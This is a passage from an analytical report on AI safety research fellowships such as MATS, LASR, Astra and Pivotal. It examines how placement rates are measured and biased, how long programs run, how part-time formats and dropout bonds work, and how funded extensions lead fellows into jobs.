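| Astra, over 80% | The first cohort, with no number | "Now", though the cohort ran in early 2024 | Working full-time in an AI safety role |

In the first row, 78% of MATS respondents were working on alignment in 2024 if independent research counts, but only 49% were if it has to be a job or internship. That 29-point gap is about three times the gap between MATS's 80% and LASR's 90%, so the ranking of the programs could easily depend on which definition each one used.

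Alumni doing independent research are hard to classify because they may be funded researchers with serious projects or people who would rather have a job and haven't found one. Jobs can be hard to classify too. Three alumni in the 2024 analysis described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two combined it with alignment. Another organizer might have counted that person as working on safety.

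Placement rates also depend on when fellows are counted. LASR's wording includes people who took a safety job and later left it, while MATS and Constellation count people who are in one "now". Astra's first fellows had probably had well over a year to find work when Constellation published its figure. LASR gave the same 90% when recruiting for summer 2026 as for winter 2027, and MATS gave the same 80% in a post that put its total at 446 fellows and in another that put it above 500, so both figures look more like standing estimates than fresh counts.

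Reporting group sizes would also make the percentages easier to interpret. LASR's cohorts have about 12 to 16 people, so one person taking a job outside AI safety can lower a cohort's rate by six to eight points. Talos, the European policy program, does better by publishing both the count and the percentage (58 of 83 alumni, or 70%).

Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began, which leaves organizers free to advertise whichever number turns out best. The audit also found that neither Talos nor LASR had published a full retrospective, and that their figures appear in a donation appeal and in recruitment posts.

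### The people missing from the numbers

MATS is unusual in stating how many alumni didn't answer its survey, so we can calculate how much their answers could change the results. If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, about 85 people didn't answer. Of the respondents, 56 were working on alignment. The share of all alumni working on alignment would therefore be 36% if none of the nonrespondents were, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who left the field and found MATS disappointing seem less likely to answer its survey than those who just joined Anthropic.

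The 2025 alumni survey may have had an even more lopsided sample. Of the 63 people who took part in the winter 2023-24 program, only ten respondents in the unsigned analysis had that program or its extension as their latest cohort. The recommendation in the analysis to treat the survey as an upper bound on what MATS achieves seems right.

Survivorship is a related bias, and a better response rate doesn't fix it. When MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have accepted, it couldn't hear from people the stipend had kept away. The same bias affects questions about most design choices. Alumni of a full-time program in Berkeley were all able to spend months there, so asking them about the location will understate how much of a problem it is.

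Another problem is knowing what alumni would have done without the program. In the 2024 analysis, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". This is a real danger, but the 30% figure isn't enough to show that it happened, because people might also be willing to take part unpaid if MATS gives them something they can't get anywhere else.

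Thomas-Walters adds that a placement brings a new person into the field only if the job would otherwise have gone to somebody worse, or to nobody. Fellows can't report this in a survey, because only the employer knows who the second-choice candidate was. If MATS mainly speeds up people who were already heading for the field, as Kidd argues, it should publish how many months fellows saved, which a placement rate doesn't measure.

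Some researchers have instead asked people already in the field how they got there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* draws on two such surveys, from 2020 and 2023. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, surveyed several hundred people, and over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their path. These surveys are better evidence that programs matter than satisfaction scores are. But they leave out everyone who went through a program and then left the field, and they can't be used to distinguish a good nine-week program from a good five-month one.

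Many people have also done more than one program. Chris Clay compiled profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after. The 72 is probably too low, since some people were still in their first fellowship.

If someone goes from SPAR to MATS and then to a safety job, both programs can count the job as a success. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between the two programs. ERA's later results depend more than MATS's on what other organizers did, because 17 of its 84 fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 at MATS. Clay also estimated how many alumni stayed in AI safety, but he did so quickly and without a formal definition, and he warned readers to treat the estimates as directional.

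### When everything changes at once

Asking the same questions every year could avoid most of these biases, since the same kinds of people would be missing each time, but only if one thing changes between cohorts. Rocket and colleagues list four main changes between the summer 2023 and winter 2023-24 programs. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, replaced its optional coaching with research management, began using all of Lighthaven, and replaced the preparatory alignment course for incoming fellows with discussions of AI strategy during the program. The program also grew from eight weeks to ten, MATS held fewer seminars, and 16 of the 23 mentors were new.

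If the winter fellows had been much happier than the summer fellows, any of the changes between the two cohorts could have been the reason. A good change could also have hidden the harm from a bad one. For example, fellows might have disliked the lower stipend but liked having research managers.

Rocket and colleagues draw some conclusions from changes over time. For example, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal when the program began, and 82% felt confident by the end. They credit a revised research plan assignment, which MATS had modeled on a real grant application. This explanation is more convincing than most, because the assignment trained the skill that improved, and an outside funder then approved 30 of the 42 fellows who applied. But the program also included a workshop on grant applications, and nobody knows how many fellows the funder would have approved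 without either.

### Studies that could isolate one choice

Randomization is the cleanest way to find out whether a program works. An organizer with 60 places could admit the 40 strongest applicants, draw lots among the next 40 for the remaining 20 places, and compare the careers of those who won and lost the draw 18 months later. The two groups would differ only by luck and by the program. Researchers in other fields have tested similar help this way. For example, Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026), in *Applying to International Opportunity*, used a randomized trial to study the effects of money and mentorship on African students applying to graduate schools abroad.

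Thomas-Walters proposes a cheaper version that needs no lottery, called a regression discontinuity design. Programs already score their applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff are probably about as good as those just below it, so a sudden jump in outcomes at that point is probably due to the program. Outcomes could come from public records, such as job profiles and conference papers, instead of another survey. Economists have used this method to study start-up accelerators, which also choose small cohorts from a large pool.

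Comparing applicants just above and just below a selection cutoff would be awkward at MATS. For summer 2026, MATS used one score to decide which 600 or so applicants reached the last round, but streams almost never picked the ones who barely got through, so people on both sides of that cutoff ended up outside the program. The useful comparison would be between the last people each stream admitted and the roughly 63 on the waitlist. Even then, many people on the waitlist may have joined Astra or LASR instead, so the study would compare MATS with the next-best fellowship rather than with no fellowship.

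Both methods also measure the program's effect on borderline applicants. If MATS is right that a few exceptional fellows account for most of its impact, these estimates could miss most of that impact.

Kidd raised practical objections to a lottery. He expects transformative AI within a few years and doesn't want to weaken a cohort for a study. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He said that he would welcome independent evaluation from a capable team, and that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results.

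These objections are much weaker against a study of a single design choice, because every selected fellow still gets a place. MATS could let its mentors choose fellows as usual, then randomly assign half the streams to meet with a research manager weekly and the other half every two weeks. It should assign whole streams rather than individual fellows, since fellows with the same mentor share advice. An organizer can't easily randomize program length or city within a cohort, but could alternate between cohorts, running ten weeks, then twelve, then ten again, and changing as little else as possible.

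The main difficulty is that cohorts are small. If two groups of 60 fellows both had a true placement rate of 80%, their observed rates would still differ by ten points or more about one time in five by chance. Most design choices probably have smaller effects than that. Alternating a design choice between cohorts also takes years, during which the job market changes. Organizers would need to pool results across programs or measure an outcome the choice affects more directly, such as how many weeks a project spent stuck.

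Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published a randomized study, a matched comparison or a follow-up of rejected applicants. After the audit appeared, ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

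## How long the core phase should be, and full-time or part-time

MATS ran a 12-week core phase in summer 2026 and a 10-week one that autumn, and it has announced 12 weeks again for the cohort starting in January 2027. It probably didn't vary the length as an experiment, and it changed other things too, adding two tracks in autumn and raising the stipend for the winter fellows. The autumn fellows finished only on December 4, too recently for a retrospective.

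Organizers therefore have to rely on reasoning to choose a length, and their choices vary widely. Among full-time programs, PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* lasted six weeks, while Astra now lasts five months.

### The case for a short core phase

An organizer can run a short program more often. MATS introduced its autumn cohort as part of a move to three fellowships a year to expand capacity. An organizer with desks and staff for 30 weeks a year can run two 15-week cohorts or three 10-week cohorts, and running three serves 50% more fellows.

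A short program is also a quick way to test whether research suits someone. Some evidence comes from the month of remote training that Neel Nanda has run before the MATS research phase. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, quote one trainee, Jay Bailey, who didn't get a place in the in-person phase but found that the training helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue interpretability in the long term. The following winter, according to Rocket and colleagues, 14 people sat in on the training knowing that they couldn't continue, so they must have expected to benefit from the month itself. A month is long enough to find out whether someone enjoys the daily work, but probably too short to find out how they cope when a promising idea fails after several weeks.

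The last advantage of a short core phase is that people can more easily take time off for it. Pivotal's nine weeks in 2026 ran from June 29 to August 28, which fits inside many universities' summer vacations, and an employer may agree to nine weeks of unpaid leave but not to five months. But many students evidently managed to leave their universities for ten weeks in term time to attend MATS. They made up 30% of its summer 2023 cohort and 48% of the next one, which ran from January to March. The share may have risen partly because most of the mentors were new that winter and attracted different people.

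Length can also affect who needs a visa. In 2025, MATS told applicants from countries in the US Visa Waiver Program that they could stay for up to 90 days. That covers 12 weeks in Berkeley but not five months.

### The case for a long one

A fellow in a short program may not have time to recover if their project fails. In the eight-week MATS program of summer 2023, fellows submitted their research plans halfway through, which left four weeks to carry them out and prepare a talk. A fellow whose main experiment failed in week six could report the failure but would have had little time to test a second idea.

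Rocket and colleagues expected most fellows to need the four-month extension after those eight weeks to turn their projects into papers, usually their first. After the ten-week winter program, fewer mentors thought MATS had advanced their research agenda than had hoped it would. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors expecting more than ten weeks allowed, which is a plausible guess. Many fellows were also looking for a way to continue by the end of the program.

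Fellows were less likely to see their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the ten-week winter program than at the end of the eight-week program, but the two extra weeks probably don't explain the difference. The share was 75% at the end of the eight-week program, up from the start, and a little over 60% at the end of the ten-week program, down from the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that the winter fellows concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly, which they could also have done in eight weeks.

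Changing direction can also be useful. In replies to comments on the summer retrospective, MATS staff wrote that some mentors play down research outputs and encourage fellows to pivot frequently, because they think this develops taste. In eight weeks, a fellow more or less has to choose between pivoting often and finishing a project. Five months gives them time to drop a bad question in the second month and still complete a project on a better one. This seems to me the best reason for a long core phase, because it serves both training and output.

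Fellows also improve with practice. One winter mentor told MATS that people get good at research partly by spending a lot of time on it, including on projects that fail. A longer program also includes more mentoring. The median winter fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week, which adds up to 20 hours over ten weeks and would be more than 40 over five months. But the mentor could have spent the additional hours on someone else.

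AI Safety Hub's 2023 program is a good example of what people can finish in 12 weeks. Five teams each worked toward a paper under a supervisor, and the organizers were "pleasantly surprised" by the quality. When they wrote about the program, workshops had accepted papers from three of the teams, and the other two were under review. However, each team had four or five members, so a fellow working alone would probably get less done. Workshops also tend to accept more preliminary work than the main conferences do.

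For some questions, none of these lengths is enough. The MATS Residency, a separate program for experienced researchers, lasts 6 to 24 months. MATS says this is because foundational problems often take years of sustained effort.

### How program lengths have changed

| Program | Earlier core phase | Latest core phase | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 8 weeks (summer 2023), 10 (winter 2023-24), 12 (summer 2026), 10 (autumn 2026) | 12 weeks (winter 2027) | None for the length; it added the autumn cohort to expand capacity |
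| Anthropic | 6 months (2025 pilot) | 4 months | None |
| Astra | About 12 weeks, with an extension of up to 3 months (January 2026) | 5 months | None for the change |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks (summer 2025) | 13 weeks (winter 2027) | One week for choosing a project, 12 for the paper |
| Pivotal | No change announced | 9 weeks (summer 2026) | None |

MATS lengthened its core phase from eight weeks to ten, but for most fellows the whole program shrank from 12 weeks to 10. According to *Summer 2023*, MATS's page about that cohort, fellows did four weeks of remote training before the eight weeks in Berkeley. In the winter, only Nanda's fellows had a separate training phase, and the others discussed AI strategy during the research phase. Many of the summer fellows had taken the training lightly, though, and about a quarter attended none of its discussion groups, partly because some mentors had told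 them to give the shared course a low priority.

MATS later went up to 12 weeks, and its return to ten in autumn 2026 now looks like an exception. The winter cohort that follows is 12 weeks long, and the summer 2027 program is planned for June 1 to August 20, also about 12 weeks. A 12-week autumn program would have ended on December 18, a month before the winter fellows arrive. But staff would have had less time to prepare for the winter cohort, and extensions, which usually begin about two weeks after the core phase, would have started around New Year's Day. MATS hasn't said whether it chose ten weeks for these reasons.

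Anthropic shortened its program instead. It originally announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and wanted each of them to be first or joint first author of a paper by the end. The program now lasts four months, with a possible extension. Anthropic's cohorts overlap, with one starting in May 2026 and another in July, so it didn't need a shorter program to start cohorts more often.

It's also hard to tell whether Anthropic's fellows lost anything by having four months instead of six. When recruiting for those two cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, but it didn't give separate figures for six-month and four-month cohorts.

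Constellation now offers every Astra fellow five months. In 2025, it advertised a fellowship of three to six months. For the cohort that started in January 2026, the core phase ended on March 31 and an extension ran until the end of June. Under the new length, a fellow who would have left in March gets two more months, while one who would have stayed for the extension gets one month less. In its advertisement for the strategy and governance stream, Constellation argues that fellows will benefit more from spending five months at its research center than from doing the same work elsewhere. That is a reason to work at the center, but it would apply to a three-month program as well.

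LASR Labs is the only one of the five programs that explains part of its length, saying that the first week is for choosing a project. The other 12 weeks match the time AI Safety Hub gave its teams in 2023, and LASR Labs appears to count those teams' papers in its own record.

Comparing core phases alone can mislead, since Pivotal offers strong projects up to six more months and MATS offers them six to twelve. The end of the core phase is more like a checkpoint for fellows who stay on, but those who don't get an extension, or who have to return to a job, get only the core phase, which is nine weeks at Pivotal.

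### Counting the hours

Whatever the length, fellows need some time before they can do much research. They have to settle on a question, read the main papers and get their code running. LASR's first week covers only the choice of project, so two full-time weeks, or 80 hours, is a reasonable guess for everything. This is how much of each program such a start-up cost would take:

| Format | Total hours | Share spent on start-up | Hours left |
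|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks at 40 hours | 400 | 20% | 320 |
| 4 months (about 17 weeks) at 40 hours | 680 | 12% | 600 |
| SPAR, 13 weeks at 20 hours | 260 | 31% | 180 |
| SPAR, 13 weeks at 10 hours | 130 | 62% | 50 |
| SPAR, 13 weeks at 5 hours | 65 | More than all of it | 0 |

The four-month program is 70% longer than the ten-week one but leaves almost 90% more time for research. The difference between the SPAR projects is much bigger. Someone who works five hours a week would run out of time before starting any research.

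SPAR mentees finish projects, so 80 hours of start-up time must be too high an estimate for many of them. One reason is that their mentors have already proposed the question. Some start-up time is also spent waiting, for example for a mentor's reply or access to a computing account, and a part-time mentee can do something else meanwhile. If starting up took two calendar weeks instead of 80 hours, it would take 15% of any 13-week project, whatever the weekly hours. The truth is probably in between, since some tasks, such as reading a difficult paper, take about as many hours part-time as full-time. A mentor who accepts someone for five hours a week should probably provide a narrow question and code that already works.

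Start-up time also weakens the argument for running more cohorts, but only slightly. If each cohort takes two weeks to start up, the organizer with 30 weeks a year gets 26 weeks of research from two 15-week cohorts and 24 from three 10-week cohorts. Running three therefore serves 50% more fellows and loses only 8% of the research time per desk. That's a good trade if a project's value grows steadily with the time spent on it, but a bad one if most projects need 12 working weeks to produce anything useful, because fellows in the shorter program would have only eight.

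### What part-time programs make possible

A full-time program excludes people who can't stop earning, leave their families or interrupt a degree. Company fellowships can be especially strict. In its pilot, Anthropic would take people with other obligations, such as coursework, only if they could still spend 40 hours a week on research. MATS has been more flexible. In 2025 it said it might adjust the time commitment in individual cases, or let someone start or leave early.

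TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is a part-time course in Australia for people who can't pause their work or studies or spend months away from their families. Its first participants included full-time software engineers, students and academic researchers. They met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025, from 9:30 a.m. to 5:00 p.m., and studied on their own during the week. They spent the last three weeks on a project. TARA was a course rather than a research fellowship, since it taught existing material under a teaching assistant, but its organizers published more about part-time participation than most fellowships do.

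AI Safety Hub's 2023 program let participants choose between part-time and full-time research. It had no money to pay them, so part-time was presumably the only realistic choice for anyone without savings.

### What they lose in continuity and mentor contact

Someone who works on a project once a week has to spend part of each session remembering where they were. TARA's figures give a rough idea of how much time this can add. The course used the curriculum of ARENA, a five-week full-time program that teaches technical skills for AI safety, and covered about one ARENA day each week. Participants spent seven and a half hours every Saturday, including any breaks, and an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes more during the week. At that rate, the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks and about 270 hours, compared with 200 hours over five 40-hour weeks. The comparison is imprecise because ARENA's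 students may also study in the evenings and may start with stronger skills. TARA took less time than this because it left out some of the material, including reinforcement learning, which several participants later said they had wanted.

Of the 19 participants who finished TARA, seven thought 14 weeks was about right, seven thought it was a little too long, and five thought it was a little too short. TARA's organizers concluded that the length was good, but perhaps no single length would have suited this group.

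Part-time schedules suit research better than coursework in one respect, because experiments can run while the researcher is away. A part-time researcher can start a long experiment on Sunday night and read the results the following weekend, while a full-time fellow may have to find other work until it finishes. This doesn't help much with writing or debugging.

Part-time fellows can get as much of their mentor's time as full-time fellows. If a mentor meets each fellow for an hour a week, a full-time fellow does 40 hours of research between meetings, while a SPAR mentee might do 10. The SPAR mentee then gets four times as much mentoring per hour of research, and is less likely to spend 30 hours on a mistake the mentor would have spotted. But the mentee also has less to show at each meeting, and may have nothing to discuss after a week of overtime at their job.

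Ten meetings with a full-time fellow support 400 hours of research, while 13 meetings with the part-time SPAR mentee support 130. If mentor time is the scarcest resource, as MATS believes, part-time fellowships use it inefficiently, though SPAR's mentors do gain experience managing research.

### Dropout and the Australian bond

Part-time programs very likely lose more people than full-time ones. Full-time fellows usually want to finish, since they may have left a job and moved to another city to take part. Quitting a part-time program frees up a mentee's evenings.

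Little published evidence shows how often this happens. SPAR's call for spring 2026 applicants gives no completion or dropout figures. AI Safety Hub could have provided the most useful comparison, since its part-time and full-time participants joined the same program in the same summer. But its account of the five projects names 22 participants without saying how many were part-time or whether anyone else started and left.

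TARA reported that 19 of the 21 people who started the program finished it. Each had paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars, which the organizers introduced to reduce dropout. Anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project got back 165 dollars, including an extra 15 as a sign of good faith.

The bond may have improved TARA's completion rate, but every participant paid it, so there was no comparison group to test this. Participants may have kept coming because they wanted their money back, or people who doubted they would finish may have decided not to pay and never joined. The second effect would raise the completion rate without making any participant more likely to finish. The group was also small, and the results from its 21 participants are consistent with a true completion rate anywhere between about 70% and 99%.

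TARA also asked those who finished how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 42%, and nine of the 19 said 30% or lower. This is some evidence that regular sessions with other people helped, but people are poor judges of what they would have done alone. The question also covered the whole curriculum, while TARA taught only part of it, and the answers don't isolate the effect of the bond.

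A bond might work less well in a research fellowship than in a course, because people who stay in a course will probably learn the material, while staying on a hopeless project may only waste more time. Some dropout is a good sign in a program that exists partly to let people try research. One TARA participant finished less motivated to work in AI safety than before, mainly because the material was so hard, and might have been better off finding that out in week four. SPAR has enough projects in each round to test how well bonds work. It could ask for a refundable bond on a random half of them and record how many mentees finish and why the others leave.

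## Extensions and the move to a job

About 75% of MATS fellows continue from the 12-week core phase into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS estimates that extensions now make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. This is consistent with six-month extensions. With 75% of fellows continuing, extensions would account for 62% of the total if they all lasted six months and 76% if they all lasted a year.

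An extension is mostly more time on the same project. During a MATS extension, fellows can work from Berkeley, London or elsewhere. They keep a mentor, who usually meets them less often, and have fewer seminars and events. Fellows who did the extension in spring 2024 had spent the ten-week core phase getting to know the field, trying out ideas and starting a project. By the end of it, they generally felt that they had only just built up momentum and were far from publishable results.

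### Who gets an extension

In early 2024, a MATS fellow who wanted to continue into the extension needed the mentor's endorsement, a research plan that impressed a panel of alumni and other contractors, and outside funding. This generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported individual researchers, or from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The winter cohort had 63 fellows. Fifty people applied for the extension, and 36 were accepted.

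MATS now pays for extensions itself. It bases its decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones, and in recent cohorts it has accepted roughly 80% of applicants. If 75% of all fellows continue, about 94% must be applying, compared with 79% in 2024. The 80% and 75% figures may not describe the same cohorts, but applying has clearly become the norm.

A mentor has watched the fellow work for ten or twelve weeks, which is better evidence than any application form, but the mentor may also want to keep a useful collaborator. Reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading don't have this motive. However, they judge only the milestones, so a capable fellow whose experiment failed in week nine may look worse than a weaker fellow with an easy project.

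Pivotal's extensions last up to six months and include funding, mentorship and office space. In late 2025, 70% of applicants from the latest cohort had received extension funding, according to a student job listing from Harvard FAS Career Services, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*. By April 2026 the figure was about 90%, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026). With about 25 fellows in a cohort, the rise could reflect a difference of five people or fewer. Pivotal's new biodefense fellowship has the same nine-week core phase but offers extensions of at most two months.

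These acceptance rates are oddly high compared with those for admission to the fellowships. Pivotal typically admits about 3% of fellowship applicants, then extends nearly every fellow who asks. Almost all the selection therefore happens when organizers know least about the applicants, even though applications, at least at MATS, only weakly predict how mentors later rate fellows. An organizer who thinks a few fellows account for most of a program's impact could admit more people for a short core phase and extend far fewer of them.

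That design would have drawbacks too. Fellows would compete with the people they work alongside, and they would have a reason to choose low-risk projects that look good by the review date. Quitting a job for a nine-week program is also easier to justify if another six months will probably follow.

### Program money instead of outside grants

When a program pays for extensions directly, fellows don't have to submit a second application to another funder, which may take weeks to answer while their savings run down. Their income is also more predictable. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey, who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, had tried working on short-term grants and found it "too stressful".

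Outside funders can also shut down. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 after its managers decided to step back, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Fellows who want to continue outside a program can still apply to its replacement, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which makes grants to individuals, typically between $10,000 and $150,000.

The main loss is an independent opinion. The outside funder that turned down some of the winter 2023-24 fellows had no stake in how MATS looked, whereas a high continuation rate helps MATS recruit. The double-blind review replaces some of the lost scrutiny, but MATS still sets the standard and decides how many fellows it can afford to keep.

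Program-funded extensions also make placement rates harder to interpret, because a fellow on an extension is arguably working in AI safety already. MATS recently reported that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were working in the field. Excluding the 2026 cohorts was sensible, since many of those fellows are probably still on extensions. But a fellow from the summer 2025 cohort could have been on a 12-month extension until late summer 2026, and MATS doesn't explain how it counts such fellows.

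Fellows also lose some independence when the program pays them. A researcher with a personal grant can fall out with a mentor, leave the program and keep the money, but the same disagreement could end a program-funded fellow's income. Fellows funded by the program also get less practice at raising money, which matters for anyone who wants to work independently or start an organization later.

Large funders now more often evaluate whole programs instead of individual fellows. Open Philanthropy gave MATS about $3.4 million in June 2024, according to *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, and later another $2.3 million for the winter 2024-25 cohort's research projects. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, a third-party copy of a grant record, then lists $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, though the site marks this entry as having failed its source check. General support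 lets MATS decide how to divide money between extensions and new places. But one funder's change of mind could threaten a whole cohort's extensions, whereas losing an individual grant usually affects only one fellow.

### What happened to the spring 2024 fellows

MATS has published one detailed account of an extension, covering 36 fellows between April 1 and July 25, 2024. About 45% worked from a shared office in London, 11% from Berkeley, and the rest remotely, mainly for visa and personal reasons. MATS surveyed fellows near the end and got 16 replies, mostly from those in London. All its information about outcomes comes from the 18 fellows, half the cohort, whom it surveyed and interviewed about five months after the extension.

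All the fellows worked full-time, and none dropped out. About 75% published a paper, forum post or codebase. Many fellows said the extension was the only part of MATS in which they had produced work they could show to others. Their satisfaction with the results was mixed. About a third fell short of their goals, a third met them, and a third exceeded them.

The extra freedom suited most of them, but some felt isolated. They advised future fellows to find collaborators early and to plan for a mentor who might be much less available than before. MATS considered adding a few soft deadlines tied to conferences. The NeurIPS deadline had fallen on May 22, only about seven weeks into the extension, so fellows needed nearly finished experiments by April to meet it.

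The move to a job went less well. At the end of the extension, fellows' median certainty about their career plans was 6.5 out of 10. At least 60% worried that they weren't technically ready for the jobs they wanted. Some of those jobs required three to five years of software or machine learning engineering experience, which fellows couldn't get from four months of research.

At the follow-up, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. A third were independent researchers and 22% were pursuing PhDs. One fellow had co-founded an organization, Decode Research. Another said they probably wouldn't have got their job at a safety organization without MATS. But MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) and had done so, though several had tried. One person joined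 such a company in a technical role outside safety.

Three of the 18 (17%) had no job. MATS said it had partly failed to prepare fellows for life after the program. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in some fellows' skills.

Some of the published figures conflict:

| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 57% of those who published anything, which would be about 43% of fellows | About 57% of all fellows |
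| Jobs at organizations | 6% at technical safety organizations | About 17% at established organizations |
| Not working on safety | 17% | 17% without a job, plus 6% in industry outside AI safety |
| Career goals | Most fellows aimed for a frontier lab | About 43% had a job at an existing organization of any kind as their first choice |
| Time of the follow-up | About five months after the extension | Three months after |

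Six independent researchers, four PhD students, three people at established organizations, one founder, one person in industry and three without jobs add up to 18, so the 17% figure for established organizations fits the sample. The 6% figure could also be right if only one of the three people at established organizations worked at a safety organization. The extension ended in late July and the data run to early December, a gap of a little over four months.

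The conflict over papers is harder to settle, and it matters more because finishing papers is a large part of the case for extensions. The job figures are also uncertain because half of the cohort is missing from them. MATS knew of about 11 fellows in full-time safety work, so the share of all 36 fellows in such work would be 31% if none of the missing half had such jobs and 81% if all of them did.

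Four or five months may also be too soon to judge. Sara Price, who told MATS she thought the extension was the most valuable part of the program, now works at Anthropic. In a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd named her as one of many alumni who wouldn't have been hired without MATS.

### Finishing projects or admitting new people

The best argument for extensions is that the program has already funded the slowest part of the project. By the end of the core phase, the fellow has a question, working code and a mentor who knows the details. If the fellow goes back to an old job, most of that is lost, and someone else may have to start again.

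It's less clear how much extensions increase what fellows publish. In the unsigned analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey, among respondents from two recent cohorts, 25 of the 32 who had done an extension (78%) had published since MATS, compared with 14 of the 21 who had done only the core phase (67%). MATS had selected the extension fellows partly for the quality of their work, so they would probably have published more anyway. The analysis also contains errors elsewhere.

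Extensions also reduce the number of people a program can take. If 90 fellows from a cohort of 120 each extend for six months, they use 2,340 weeks of funding, enough for 195 more people to do a 12-week core phase. The program could probably take somewhat fewer than 195, because new fellows need more events and staff attention than fellows on extensions.

New fellows also need more of their mentors' time. If mentors are the scarcest resource, as MATS believes, many of those 195 people would have nobody to supervise them, and an extension is a good way to get more research from a mentor who has already done the hardest part of the teaching. If money is scarcer, extensions do take places from new people. Money may soon be easier to find, though. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a bet that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few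 organizations to absorb it.

The shortage of jobs strengthens the case for extensions, because admitting more fellows without more jobs for them will mostly add to the number of people looking for work. A fellow who stays can at least do useful research while job hunting.

A fellow with a half-written paper may need only two or three months to finish it, and by the tenth month of an extension, a fellow is doing something close to a job without a permanent contract. Organizers could give most fellows enough time to reach the next suitable conference deadline and reserve a full year for those whose research program needs it. Pivotal offers "up to" six months, which allows for shorter extensions, while the shortest extension MATS advertises is six months.

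Long extensions might also delay the search for a job. Kidd responds in the same discussion that the best fellows would leave if they had anywhere better to go, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a leading safety organization. This argument is convincing for fellows who already have an offer. But fellows have to apply to get offers, and those with an absorbing project and another nine months of funding have an easy reason to put off applying.

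The spring 2024 fellows' experience gives some support to this worry. Some worked on their career plans regularly, but MATS had no deliberate process to help them do so. Fellows mentioned being unsure whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option. This doesn't prove that the extension delayed anybody, since people with poor prospects may have been more likely to stay, but it suggests that extra months alone won't lead to a job.

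Some fellows mainly need an introduction to an employer. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Of all respondents, 39% would have benefited from job recommendations. After the spring extension, MATS planned more career coaching, help with applications, and earlier attention to fellows with visa problems, technical gaps or only one plan.

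### Other bridges to a job

Constellation starts this work much earlier. According to Opportunities for Youth's *Constellation Astra Fellowship 2026* (2025), it planned to give the January 2026 Astra cohort individual career coaching and recruiting support from week 2, and to have staff help fellows find jobs or start organizations from week 12. Constellation kept the career support when it moved to a single five-month program.

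The choice of mentors helps determine where fellows get jobs. Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join organizations that take part in the program, so a fellow's mentor may work for their next employer. Michael Chen worked with METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. He was later listed as an Astra mentor. The disadvantage is that a fellow who discovers a different interest in month three may have picked the wrong mentor for getting a job in that area.

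Constellation's staff advise fellows who want to start an organization on hiring, fundraising, communications and running a business. It also has a separate incubator for new organizations and a funded visiting fellowship of three to six months, but the visiting fellowship is for people who already work full-time on AI safety.

When a company runs the fellowship, it can hire fellows directly, as Anthropic has done with more than a third of its fellows. Fellows in the Anthropic stream at MATS get a similar advantage. They often receive further funding and mentorship to finish their project, usually as first or joint first author of a paper. But a host company has less reason to find jobs elsewhere for the fellows it doesn't want to hire.

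In August 2026, MATS announced a much longer transitional program, the MATS Residency. It will take up to 30 people a year, in three intakes, for 6 to 24 months. Residents will work from London, Berkeley or Washington, DC, and must be there in person at least a third of the time. *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, MATS's overview for applicants, lists pay of $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits and computing with no preset limit. The lowest salary would cover the stipends of eight fellows for a 12-week core phase.

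Residents choose one of three tracks:

| Track | Length | Intended for | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 6 to 24 months | Experienced people moving into AI safety, or ready for a job but held up | A "Placement Desk" tracks openings, gives career advice and writes referral letters |
| Anchor | 1 to 2 years | Independent researchers who want a staff position | A review at 12 months guides the second year |
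| Incubation | 6 to 24 months | People founding a research agenda or an organization | Help with fundraising and launch, or with closing down |

The Residency doesn't replace the fellowship for newcomers. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* advises people who mainly lack a visible record in AI safety to consider Bridge or possibly a fellowship, and people who mainly lack money or computing power to consider a grant. Bridge is also meant for established professionals who can't uproot their lives for a fellowship.

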